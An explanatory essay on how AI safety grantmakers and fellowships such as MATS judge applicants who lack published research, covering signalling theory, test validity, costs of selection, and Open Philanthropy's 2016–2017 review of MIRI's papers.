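# How AI safety funders and employers judge candidates who have not published research

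## What can show research ability before there is published research?

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act on aims their developers did not intend. Much of the work is experimental. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal workings to explain its outputs, and AI control researchers design safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its users. A smaller branch is theoretical and uses proofs and conceptual analysis. Many people who want to join come from other fields, such as software engineering, physics or law, and they usually need a grant, fellowship or job before they have written a paper.

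An academic hiring committee can read a candidate's papers and see who has cited them. When a candidate has few or no papers, evaluators need other evidence, and what they should look for depends on the work. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors for about three months, divides its places into streams led by different mentors. According to MATS's stream descriptions, mentors in one AI control stream look for solid Python programming skills, while a mentor in agent foundations, a theoretical area, describes an applicant's fit as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Mentors in most streams also want some research taste, meaning judgement about which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. This is harder to test than Python skills.

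### Who decides on newcomers

Newcomers can't apply directly for most of the money in AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $409 million to the field in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The foundation finds most of its grantees through its own research, and several other large foundations don't accept unsolicited proposals. Individuals apply to smaller programmes, and two of the best known changed hands in 2026.

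The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran it. One of its managers explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the managers had other valuable work to do, and that some of the most exciting grants, including grants to individuals, had also caused the most legal difficulty for the charity that housed the fund. EA Funds opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which is still open to individuals and typically grants $10,000 to $150,000. In September, Coefficient Giving passed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. BlueDot's *Grants* page lists 84 career transition grants worth $5.3 million and 1,359 "rapid grants" worth $4.3 million, averaging a little over $3,000.

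Other funders spread the judging among many people. In a regranting scheme, donors give budgets to people who know the field, called regrantors, who each decide alone what to fund. Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, reports in *Where regrantors give* that 22 regrantors made 331 such grants, worth $5.1 million in total. At Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, part-time evaluators rank projects, and several donors then split the cost of those they want to support. It expects to grant about $45 million in its first round.

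Acceptance rates vary widely between funders. A 2026 round run by grantmaking.ai, a new initiative under Manifund, funded 33 of 581 applications, or 5.7%. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% between January 2022 and April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). The two funds had different applicants, so the gap doesn't show a trend, but someone whom one funder turned down in 2026 could infer little from that about their chances with another.

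Researchers usually enter the field through fellowships. MATS has trained 446 fellows in four years and in 2026 moved to three cohorts a year. For the summer 2026 cohort, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, for four months at a time, and tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, earlier machine learning experience or published papers. OpenAI began a pilot fellowship in September 2026. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) expected 2,000 to 2,500 people across the field to finish fellowships during the year, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

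The employers are AI companies, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. They often hire people who have already been selected for a fellowship. More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows went on to work there full-time, and MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Selection for a three- or four-month fellowship therefore also matters for later employment.

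AI safety has few grantmakers. Zurek cites an estimate of 30 to 60 worldwide, who together distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The time an application takes depends on the programme. BlueDot estimates 15 minutes for a rapid grant application and 45 minutes for a career transition grant application. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular streams, two on a coding assessment and three on a work test.

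### Legibility is separate from quality

An evaluator with a few minutes per application will favour evidence they can read in that time. This property is usually called legibility, a term the political scientist James C. Scott brought into wide use with *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott described how early modern governments struggled to tax and conscript people whose names, measures and land rights followed local customs that outside officials did not know. Governments responded with permanent surnames, uniform measures and cadastral maps, which record the size and owner of each plot. With such a map, an official could work out what a village owed without visiting it, although the map left out most of what the farmers knew about their land.

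A person's legibility is how easily an evaluator who does not know them can read and check evidence of their ability. Some evidence, such as a warm reference letter, is easy to read but hard to check. A long proof is hard to read, but the right mathematician can check it easily, while other evaluators will struggle to do either. Legibility therefore depends on the evaluator as well as the applicant, and a funder can make the same application more legible by bringing in a specialist reader.

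An application can be a poor guide to research ability. An engineer who has spent three years finding subtle faults in a company's model training has a skill close to what an experimental safety team needs, but if outsiders can't see the code, the application may contain only one line about it. A tidy public repository that follows a tutorial step by step can look much like research at a glance. Evaluators know about this problem. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a grants round, not confined to AI safety, that funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. *ACX Grants Results 2025* told rejected applicants that many of their ideas were great, and that the program had declined some because it could not evaluate them in enough depth to feel comfortable.

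Scott also argued that making something legible tends to change it. German foresters replaced mixed woods with rows of a single species, partly so that they could count the timber, and the later plantings did badly. Applicants have a similar reason to reshape their work. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a review of rejection letters from more than twenty organisations, found that one of the most common pieces of advice was to publish or work in public. This is sensible advice for people whose ability nobody can see, but it also pushes them towards quick projects that look good and away from hard questions, where a month of thinking may produce nothing they can show.

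### Credentials, signals and work samples

A credential, such as a doctorate in machine learning, is a certificate of ability issued by an institution. The evaluator relies on the university's examiners instead of repeating their work.

A signal is anything observable that correlates with ability without being the ability itself. For example, people who score well on a timed coding assessment may also write experiments well, even though research doesn't consist of solving short programming puzzles. Credentials often act as signals too. In the economics of signalling, a signal keeps its value only while capable people can produce it more easily than others can.

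A work sample is a piece of work similar to what the job or grant requires. An applicant for an interpretability post might submit a replication of a published interpretability result, with code and a note on where it failed. The sample shows the evaluator some of the applicant's ability directly, if the applicant did the work. Evaluators must judge how closely it has to match the job. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* page calls relevant safety work the most useful evidence, accepts "strong analogous work" from other fields, and lets people without a sample suggest other evidence. Coefficient Giving's version of the programme had relied more on application documents. *Career development and transition funding* asked for a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a CV and academic transcripts, with a brief interview in some cases.

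The table lists the main kinds of evidence. A work test is a graded task of a few hours, done as part of an application. In a work trial, the candidate does real work, usually paid, for days or months before a longer commitment. The entries on faking are rough, and AI assistance has made several kinds of evidence easier to fake.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who must spend time | How easily it is faked |
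|---|---|---|---|
| Degree or prize | Mastery of taught material, persistence | Applicant: years. Evaluator: seconds | Hard; the institution can confirm it |
| Coding assessment | Speed and accuracy on set problems | Applicant: an hour or two. Evaluator: almost none | Easy without supervision |
| Public code or essays | Choice of question, execution, writing | Applicant: weeks or months. Evaluator: an hour for a real reading | Fairly easy; outsiders cannot see who helped |
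| Reference | Conduct over months of shared work | Referee and evaluator: minutes each | Hard to forge, easy to inflate |
| Earlier fellowship place | An earlier selector's judgement | Applicant: months. Evaluator: seconds | Hard |
| Interview | Reasoning aloud, response to questions | Both sides: about an hour | Moderately hard; rehearsal helps |
| Work test | Performance on a task like the job | Applicant: hours. Evaluator: time to grade | Easy without supervision |
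| Work trial | Real work, including work with colleagues | Both sides: days to months | Hard |

Evaluators can most quickly assess evidence that comes from someone else's earlier judgement or an automated score. Evidence closer to the work itself takes longer to read, so a programme with two thousand applicants can review it only for the few who pass a quicker screen.

### How to tell whether evidence predicts anything

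The standard measure of a selection method is its predictive validity, which is how strongly candidates' scores correlate with their later performance. The correlation ranges from 0, if scores are no guide to performance, to 1, if they predict it perfectly. According to Zurek, even the best methods correlate only moderately with job performance.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and the programme admits the 100 with the highest scores on a test that correlates moderately (0.5) with later research performance. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 32 of those admitted will be among the 100 applicants who would perform best, compared with about 10 if places were assigned by lottery. The programme would still reject about 68 of the best 100.

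Those 68 people are false negatives, meaning that the programme rejected them but they would have done well. A false positive is someone it accepted who then does poorly. The number of each depends on what counts as doing well, since plenty of the people admitted from outside the top 100 would still be good researchers. Whatever the standard, the programme sees only its false positives, who struggle for three months. The false negatives go elsewhere, and nobody records how they might have done. A programme that learns only from the errors it sees will tend to become more cautious about whom it accepts.

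Another common statistic is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen accepted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC helps show which parts of an application track the final decision, but it can mislead because that decision is the selectors' opinion. If reviewers put great weight on famous universities, university prestige will have a high AUC for acceptance, whether or not it has anything to do with research.

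The obvious way to check a test is to compare the scores of the people a programme admitted with how they later did. This runs into range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when one measures it only among people who were already selected. In the example above, everyone admitted scored in the top tenth, so their scores lie close together. Their spread, measured as a standard deviation, is only about 0.41 of the spread among all applicants. The other causes of good research, such as a well-chosen project or an attentive mentor, vary as much as they ever did. If r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the ratio of the two spreads, the correlation among those admitted is

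r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.5 and u = 0.41, this gives a correlation of about 0.23. The drop from 0.5 comes entirely from looking at a narrower group, not from any change in the test. If the programme had admitted half its applicants, the correlation would have been about 0.33. If it had admitted one in twenty, close to the rate at MATS in summer 2026, it would have been about 0.21.

A director who found a correlation of 0.23 among fellows and dropped the test as nearly worthless would be making a mistake, because the people selected with it would perform, on average, almost 0.9 standard deviations better than the average applicant. But a bad test also produces a low correlation among fellows. To tell whether the test is good or bad, the programme needs at least the spread of scores among everyone who applied.

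Even then, the formula holds only if the test alone decided who got in, and few programmes work that way. Someone admitted with a poor coding score usually had another strength, perhaps an outstanding reference. Among the people admitted, low scores therefore go together with other strengths, and the correlation between score and performance can disappear or even turn negative. The cleanest check is to admit some applicants regardless of score and see how they do. But with 126 offers for 2,203 applicants, each person admitted this way would take a place from a mentor's preferred candidate.

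## Why must competence be shown before the grant or the job?

AI safety funders and employers ask for evidence of competence first because they often can't count on the conditions that make it practical to choose people by trial. In a trial, a programme admits anyone plausible, watches them work and keeps those who do well, which avoids most of the judging beforehand. Employers in other fields do something similar with probation periods. This works when a trial costs little, when good work soon looks different from bad, and when there is room for many people to try.

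### The applicant knows more than the evaluator

The economist Michael Spence gave the standard account of this problem in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). He compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer pays a known wage for work of unknown value and may not learn that value for some time. The employer also has little reason to believe what applicants say about their own ability, because most people apply for jobs too rarely to build a reputation for honesty about it.

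Spence argued that employers could instead learn about applicants' ability from signals, which are things applicants can change about themselves, such as their education, but not their age. A signal separates strong applicants from weak ones only if it takes the strong ones less money, time or effort to acquire. If it took everyone the same amount, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

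His example has two groups of workers, a weaker one whose work is worth 1 and a stronger one whose work is worth 2. Each unit of education costs a weaker worker 1 and a stronger worker 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker would have to spend 1.5 to raise their wage by 1, so they don't get the education. A stronger worker gets it because the same raise costs them only 0.75. The employer is therefore right to believe that educated workers are better, even though education in this example teaches nobody anything.

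Any standard between 1 and 2 units of education separates the groups equally well, because weaker workers would also meet a lower one and stronger workers would give up on a higher one. Raising the standard within this range therefore costs the stronger workers more without giving the employer any more information. Everyone can end up worse off than if nobody signalled. If the groups are the same size and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With the standard at 1.5 units, weaker workers get 1 and stronger workers keep 1.25 after paying for their education.

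AI safety applicants run a similar risk. If fellowships come to expect two finished projects where one used to be enough, applicants may do twice the unpaid work while evaluators learn little more. But in Spence's model, the employer hires everyone and varies only the wages. A fellowship turns most applicants away and uses the evidence to choose who gets to do the research, so the evidence can be worth having even when it takes a lot of work to produce.

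A project is good evidence of competence only if weaker researchers find it harder to complete, and this condition is difficult to meet. A three-month project is easier for a good researcher, but it is also easier for anyone with savings and no dependants. A mediocre applicant with free time may find it easier than a talented one with a full-time job. AI assistance weakens the evidence further by making a polished project easy for almost everyone to produce.

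Even so, an employer can learn a lot from a finished project. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, written in 2023 by someone who ran hiring rounds at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compares two candidates for an interpretability job. Both have a decent machine learning background and interesting ideas, but one has also spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code. Although three months is short compared with their roughly five years of similar education, the employer can judge this candidate's skill, productivity and endurance much better. Candidates can learn from such projects too, since newcomers to research, unlike Spence's workers, often don't know which group they belong to. The author more than once discovered by doing a project that a research direction was a poor personal fit.

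### Poor research can go unnoticed for a long time

Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, noted that differences in ability may not be evident to an employer at hiring "or even soon thereafter". In AI safety the delay can be very long. Some researchers study whether a method would control a system that nobody has built yet, and experiments on today's models only partly answer that. Policy work has the same problem. A grantmaker quoted in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* said that even political advocates have little idea which of their actions helped, and often disagree strongly about it.

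In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Organisations told him that even three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

People who know MATS well have also disagreed about whether its fellows were getting better or worse. One of its leaders pointed to rising mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores. A critic from another AI safety organisation thought the typical fellow had got worse over several cohorts, and said that half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. The MATS leader disputed this. They disagreed partly about what makes a good fellow, since many mentors mainly wanted people who could run experiments well, while the critic cared more about understanding the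 risk.

This argument for advance evidence is weaker for experimental work, because an experienced colleague can often tell within weeks whether someone's code runs and whether their controls make sense. It is strongest in theory and policy, where newcomers also have the least to show. Slow feedback makes it harder for evaluators to improve, since a funder who won't know for years which grants succeeded can't tell which selection methods worked and may keep using a bad one.

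### When a test is worth its cost

How much evidence to demand from a candidate depends on how much a mistaken choice would cost. MATS (2026) advertised a ten-week autumn fellowship, from 28 September to 4 December. Each fellow receives a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, about $30,000 in total before housing, office space and the mentor's time.

Suppose that supporting a newcomer costs $60,000 in total, that a success is worth $400,000 to the field, and that 10% of applicants would succeed. A programme that picks applicants at random spends $60,000 per person and produces an average of $40,000 in value, so it loses an average of $20,000 per person.

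Now suppose the programme gives every applicant a work test that costs $2,000, and that 70% of the applicants who would succeed pass it, along with 20% of the others. Among 1,000 applicants, 100 would succeed, and 70 of them pass along with 180 of the rest. Of the 250 who pass, 28% would therefore succeed. The programme spends $2 million on tests and $15 million on support, and its 70 successes are worth $28 million. That leaves $11 million, or $11,000 per applicant, although the programme turns away 30 of the 100 people who would have succeeded.

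The answer changes with the value of a success:

| Value of one success | Support everyone, gain per applicant | Test first, gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | −$40,000 | −$3,000 |
| $400,000 | −$20,000 | $11,000 |
| $1 million | $40,000 | $53,000 |
| $4 million | $340,000 | $263,000 |

Nobody knows what a successful safety researcher is worth, but the test is the best choice for any value between about $243,000 and $1.43 million, a nearly sixfold range. Below that range, the programme should support nobody. Above it, the programme should skip the test and support everyone, because the able people the test would miss are worth more than the money it would save.

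People who want funders to take more risks often compare grants to early investment in start-ups, where one huge success pays for many failures. The last row of the table illustrates this argument. The usual reply is that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant can do damage, for instance by paying someone who handles dangerous information carelessly. If each failure in the example also did $100,000 worth of harm, a success would have to be worth about $3.8 million, rather than $1.43 million, for supporting everyone to be better than testing.

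The $2,000 should also include the value of applicants' time. A programme that counts only its own grading costs will set tests that are too long, because it leaves out the hours applicants spend on them.

### Mentors' time is scarcer than money

The case for supporting everyone depends on the programme having room for them. Suppose mentors can take only 100 of the 1,000 applicants. If the programme fills the places by lottery, about ten fellows will succeed. If it tests applicants until 100 have passed, it will need about 400 tests, costing $800,000, and about 28 fellows will succeed. If each success is worth $4 million, the extra 18 are worth $72 million. When places are limited, testing becomes more attractive as the value of a success rises.

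Teichman's interviewees described a similar situation. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, and more funding doesn't quickly produce more senior researchers. Organisations respond with what the MATS report calls "hyper-selectivity". They look for people who can work with little supervision and contribute immediately, and they rely heavily on colleagues who have already worked with a candidate. The Apollo Research hirer had similarly said in 2023 that AI safety organisations could choose people who would contribute almost from the first day, while employers in other industries expected to spend the first couple of months training new staff. Applicants therefore pay for much of their own training.

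According to MATS, each of its cohorts has more than 100 fellows and more than 50 mentors, or roughly two fellows per mentor. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025.

AI tools have not relieved the shortage. Interviewees said experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code from AI agents, whereas junior engineers often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. The organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste.

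There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. Teichman's report summarises impressions from interviews, mostly with people who select candidates, and people who set high standards tend to think those standards are necessary. Some large organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount limits prevented them from doing so. Zurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which looks odd if the shortage is of mentors' time.

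Places may go unfilled because a struggling fellow takes up hours that a mentor could spend on their own research. It can therefore make sense to turn down the best remaining applicant even when a desk and a stipend are available. The number of places then depends on how much help mentors expect a newcomer to need, which they have to guess from the application.

### Lenient funders attract projects that others rejected

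A new or generous funder faces a version of what economists call adverse selection, because people whom other funders have turned down keep applying. In insurance, the worry is that the people most eager to buy insurance are those most likely to claim.

In the example above, 750 of the first programme's 1,000 applicants fail its test, and only 30 of those 750, or 4%, would succeed. Suppose all 750 then apply to a second funder with an equally good test. About 21 of the 30 pass, along with 144 others, so about 13% of those who pass would succeed. If a success is worth $400,000, the second funder loses about $4,000 per applicant, while the first gained $11,000 per applicant with the same method. The second funder breaks even only if a success is worth about $543,000. This calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both miss the same kind of person, the second funder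 does worse.

The Long-Term Future Fund saw other funders support projects it had rejected because of problems that a new funder reading only the proposal would have missed. One of its managers described several cases, with details changed to keep the applicants anonymous. In one, an academic proposed what the application called a new line of research, in a field none of the managers knew. A respected scientist from a neighbouring field told the fund that the work was a common line of inquiry there. Another applicant sounded smart and had a promising plan, but had produced no results from an earlier research grant and had not explained why. In other cases the fund found credible evidence of serious misconduct, such as plagiarism or faked data.

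Some donors even relied on the fund's judgement without asking for it. They told another of its managers that they had supported projects because they were confident the fund would also support them, only more slowly, but the fund had already rejected several of those projects.

A rejection is still weak evidence against a project. Most rejections happened because the fund thought the likely results didn't justify the cost, not because the applicant had a hidden problem. The manager also described an applicant with a few minor warning signs whom another funder had already supported, apparently without the same checks. As far as the manager could tell, none of the worries came true.

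Funders can protect themselves by comparing notes on applicants, as the Long-Term Future Fund and a team at Open Philanthropy did fairly regularly. This takes time, raises data protection problems and can lead every funder to adopt one person's impression. Suppose five funders each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a capable applicant. If they judge independently, the chance that all five reject that person is about 0.2%. If four of them defer to the fifth, it is 30%. But independent judgment also makes it more likely that a harmful project will be funded. If each funder has a 10% chance of approving such a project, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five will.

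It may therefore make sense for funders to share facts, such as an undelivered project or faked data, but judge for themselves whether an idea is promising. Facts and opinions are hard to separate in practice, since a statement like "the published work lacks rigour" is partly fact and partly opinion.

### Was effective altruism "vetting-constrained"?

All these arguments hold only if someone has time to look at the evidence. In 2019, people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the money for AI safety, began to dispute that assumption. *EA is vetting-constrained* first appeared anonymously because its author feared harming projects that needed funding. The movement had billions of dollars and plenty of talented people looking for work, and the author estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations could use both. The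 author wanted to explain why those organisations weren't growing.

Grantmakers had either assessed these organisations and judged them not good enough, or lacked the time to assess them and avoided the risk. The author thought both had happened but put more weight on the lack of time, mostly because of anecdotes. One grantmaker said it lacked the expertise to assess a start-up's project and so relied more on references. Another start-up approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its decision and at one point admitted that it couldn't review the application properly.

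Denise Melchin, who managed a fund for projects supporting the movement itself, replied that she had received fewer applications than expected and had time to spare. The fund had supported roughly a quarter of them, about half were clearly not good enough, and further checks on the borderline cases had confirmed her first impression. She thought the real limit was a lack of mentoring and active searching. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy said that funders had already made some of the easier grants, and that the remaining ones took more work because the team needed advice or a different focus, or because the case was confusing. She suspected that lowering the bar would be bad for the world, though she couldn't easily explain why. Jan Kulveit of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, thought that hiring more grantmakers would help less than people expected, because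 they would still have to consult the same few senior experts on difficult proposals.

Another commenter doubted this last point, noting that venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in the fields they invest in. Someone else observed that the amount of vetting needed depends on the funder's standard, from none if the funder accepts everything to more than anyone could do if the standard is high enough. This makes the original question hard to settle, because a funder could explain the same rejection by a lack of time to check or by a wish to be very sure. Melchin gave the clearest figures, but her fund was small, with about 12 applications per round a year later.

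The author returned to the subject in 2021, after a fund rejected a project that its applicants had given a 20% chance. The author proposed a kind of subscription, in which funders make small first grants freely, talk to each recipient about once a month, and stop paying when the work no longer looks promising. The author had once been funded this way and decided to quit partly because the funder eventually stopped. Under this scheme, grantmakers observe the work instead of requiring some of the evidence in advance. But it takes an hour of a grantmaker's time per person per month, and it works only where the grantmaker can learn something from a month's progress.

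According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors gave around $9 million to the field in 2017, while Coefficient Giving alone plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, restated the 2019 complaint from the funder's side in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He wrote that when the organization hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year.

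Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was sceptical and said he could immediately name five organisations that could use another $10 million. Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recruits temporary grantmakers who allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. Alexander asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if those quick judgements are good enough. Muehlhauser replied that some uses of money do good but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, and that others were waiting for someone to investigate them. He added that many of the new staff would look for gaps in the field and recruit founders to fill them, which takes much longer than assessing applications.

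Coefficient Giving had the same difficulty in its own recruitment. Coefficient Giving (2026) advertised for ten or more grantmakers and senior generalists, and Muehlhauser said it had extended the deadline because too few people had applied. A rejected applicant later posted what they said was the rejection email, which mentioned more than 1,500 applications. Muehlhauser said Coefficient Giving often hires fewer people than planned, partly because managers' time is also scarce. He said recent graduates can do well in the job, but someone more experienced has to manage them.

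Coefficient Giving has since shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in August alone, about as much as in the whole of 2025. Its grantmaking is still limited mainly by staff time.

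Newcomers have gained less from this than you might expect from the totals. Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals so that staff could spend time recruiting founders, and much of its growth has gone into very large grants. Its example of a fast decision is a grant it approved 12 days after the first conversation, which gave an initial $10 million to an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The founder, Jacob Tsimerman, has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so the grantmakers had little need to check whether he could do research.

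## How have AI safety funders judged unproven applicants?

Some AI safety funders have explained particular decisions in great detail. An early example concerns the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Like many individual newcomers, it wanted money for research that few outsiders could assess.

### GiveWell looks for signs of competence

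In 2012, Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, and people kept asking him about the Singularity Institute. The institute argued that an AI far more intelligent than humans would probably wipe them out unless its designers gave it goals compatible with human values, and it wanted to develop the theory for doing that. Karnofsky declined to recommend the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012).

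Some of his objections were to the institute's ideas. For example, he thought it had neglected the option of building AI as a tool, like a route planner that suggests routes and leaves the user to act on them. He had long stayed out of this debate because he assumed other people were better qualified. But after talking at length with the institute's supporters and reading what they recommended, he still hadn't found a convincing answer.

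Karnofsky also doubted that the Singularity Institute's staff were capable of doing the job. GiveWell's standard criteria usually let it avoid such personal judgements, but he thought he had to give a lot of weight to general competence here because the institute wasn't repeating activities that had worked before.

Karnofsky looked for evidence that a non-specialist could check and found little. Supporters mentioned the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as impressive backers, but he couldn't find a public statement in which either man endorsed the institute's specific views, and he suspected from their talks that they disagreed with it. The institute's essays about rationality were enjoyable, but he compared them to essays about what makes a good basketball player, which don't show that the author can play. He would have been more impressed by a successful business, a prestigious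 award or a clear innovation. The institute also seemed to publish little for the size of its staff, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time and is now at Coefficient Giving, read a draft and agreed with the criticism of the institute's past organisational competence. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser later added that the institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements, that developing commercial products would distract it from its main work, and that research on events decades away can't give quick feedback. His objection to commercial products was reasonable, because a profitable company is good evidence of judgement and persistence but poor evidence of mathematical ability, and most good mathematicians never start one.

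Karnofsky replied that the broader an organisation's mission, the more impressive its staff need to be. A group with a narrow aim can promise specific results that donors can check. If a group says it will reduce AI risk in general, mostly by building a community, donors have little to check and must rely on their opinion of the people. By the same reasoning, an applicant who asks for six months to explore needs stronger evidence of ability than one who proposes to replicate a particular experiment, because the funder will find it harder to tell afterwards whether the six months went well.

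Karnofsky also explained how the institute could change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of response if the institute's leaders had approved them. He did not promise to read comments from the public, because enough people were willing to write them to take up all his time.

### Open Philanthropy sends MIRI's papers to reviewers

By 2016, Karnofsky was executive director of the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), and MIRI had produced papers. Most belonged to its agent foundations programme, which used logic and probability theory to study how an ideal reasoner should work. One problem was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove or disprove.

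Open Philanthropy still found the work difficult to judge and set up an extensive review. MIRI chose five of its best recent results, favouring work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what the next few researchers hired with its money might achieve. Four of the results existed as papers or drafts, and two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers read each one. The advisers included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI presented the fifth result in person. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme, and the advisers and grantmakers then discussed it for a day.

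Reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. After discussing it with the advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other work it might fund. The advisers thought the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

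Some reviewers were unsure of their own verdicts. One reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) described the researchers as smart but lacking "real computer science sensibilities", and admitted looking at some of MIRI's other papers "not very carefully".

MIRI had expected a lukewarm response. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, sent Open Philanthropy his forecasts beforehand and later published them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). The table compares his forecasts for the outside reviewers with Open Philanthropy's summary of their views.

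| Paper | Forecast: bad / middling / good | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 35% / 57% / 8% | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% / 65% / 10% | Technically impressive |

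Soares did well on the first three papers and was too pessimistic about the last, which had appeared at a conference on theorem proving. Open Philanthropy also had the most trouble finding a qualified outside reader for that paper.

His accuracy doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong. MIRI had said that, without time for much more discussion, they would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If so, their reaction is weak evidence about the quality of the work. Suppose that good work leaves a reviewer unimpressed 80% of the time and poor work 95% of the time. Someone who initially thought the work equally likely to be good or poor would still give it a 46% chance of being good after one unimpressed review. Seven such reviews would reduce this to 23% if the reviewers made unrelated mistakes, but reviewers trained in the same field might well misjudge the work for the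 same reason.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, thought technical difficulty was the wrong thing to look for. He expected the ideas that would eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, and thought reviewers who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would believe they could have come up with those ideas too. He thought a difficult proof usually meant MIRI was still confused about the subject. He may have been right, but his view gives a funder no way to tell a deep simple idea from a shallow one. Soares hoped people would find MIRI's mathematical intuitions easier to judge once it had a record of solving problems or failing to, but Open Philanthropy had to decide before then.

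In its public response, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable but remained more confident than the reviewers. Two of the papers the reviewers had found unimportant had led directly to the fifth result, logical induction, which is a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. MIRI suggested that if the reviewers hadn't foreseen this, either MIRI had explained the papers badly or their importance was hard for anyone to judge from the papers alone.

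Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It decided against a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, although it thought one could argue for any amount between zero and $1.5 million a year. It gave something partly because it was unsure of its own assessment. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work, so the others might have been missing something. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI credit for drawing attention to the problem of AI systems' goals as early as 2001, when very few people were interested, and for helping other researchers get started.

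Part of the money was a "participation grant" for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review, whereas individual applicants usually aren't paid for their time.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

In 2017, sooner than planned, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, close to the amount it had turned down a year earlier. Because it had since made several other grants in the field, it was less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. The main new evidence came from a machine learning expert with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety, who had reviewed the logical induction result and thought very highly of it. Most of what its advisers said still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but it had become more confident that the research had a real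 chance of being extremely valuable.

There is a case for giving one reader so much influence, even after so many others were unimpressed. In the example above, good work gets an enthusiastic review 20% of the time and poor work only 5% of the time, so a single enthusiastic review raises the chance that the work is good from 50% to 80%. That 80% is too high if the funder has been looking for an enthusiast. With ten independent reviewers, at least one would be enthusiastic about good work 89% of the time and about poor work 40% of the time. If you knew only that at least one of the ten was enthusiastic, the chance that the work is good would be about 69%.

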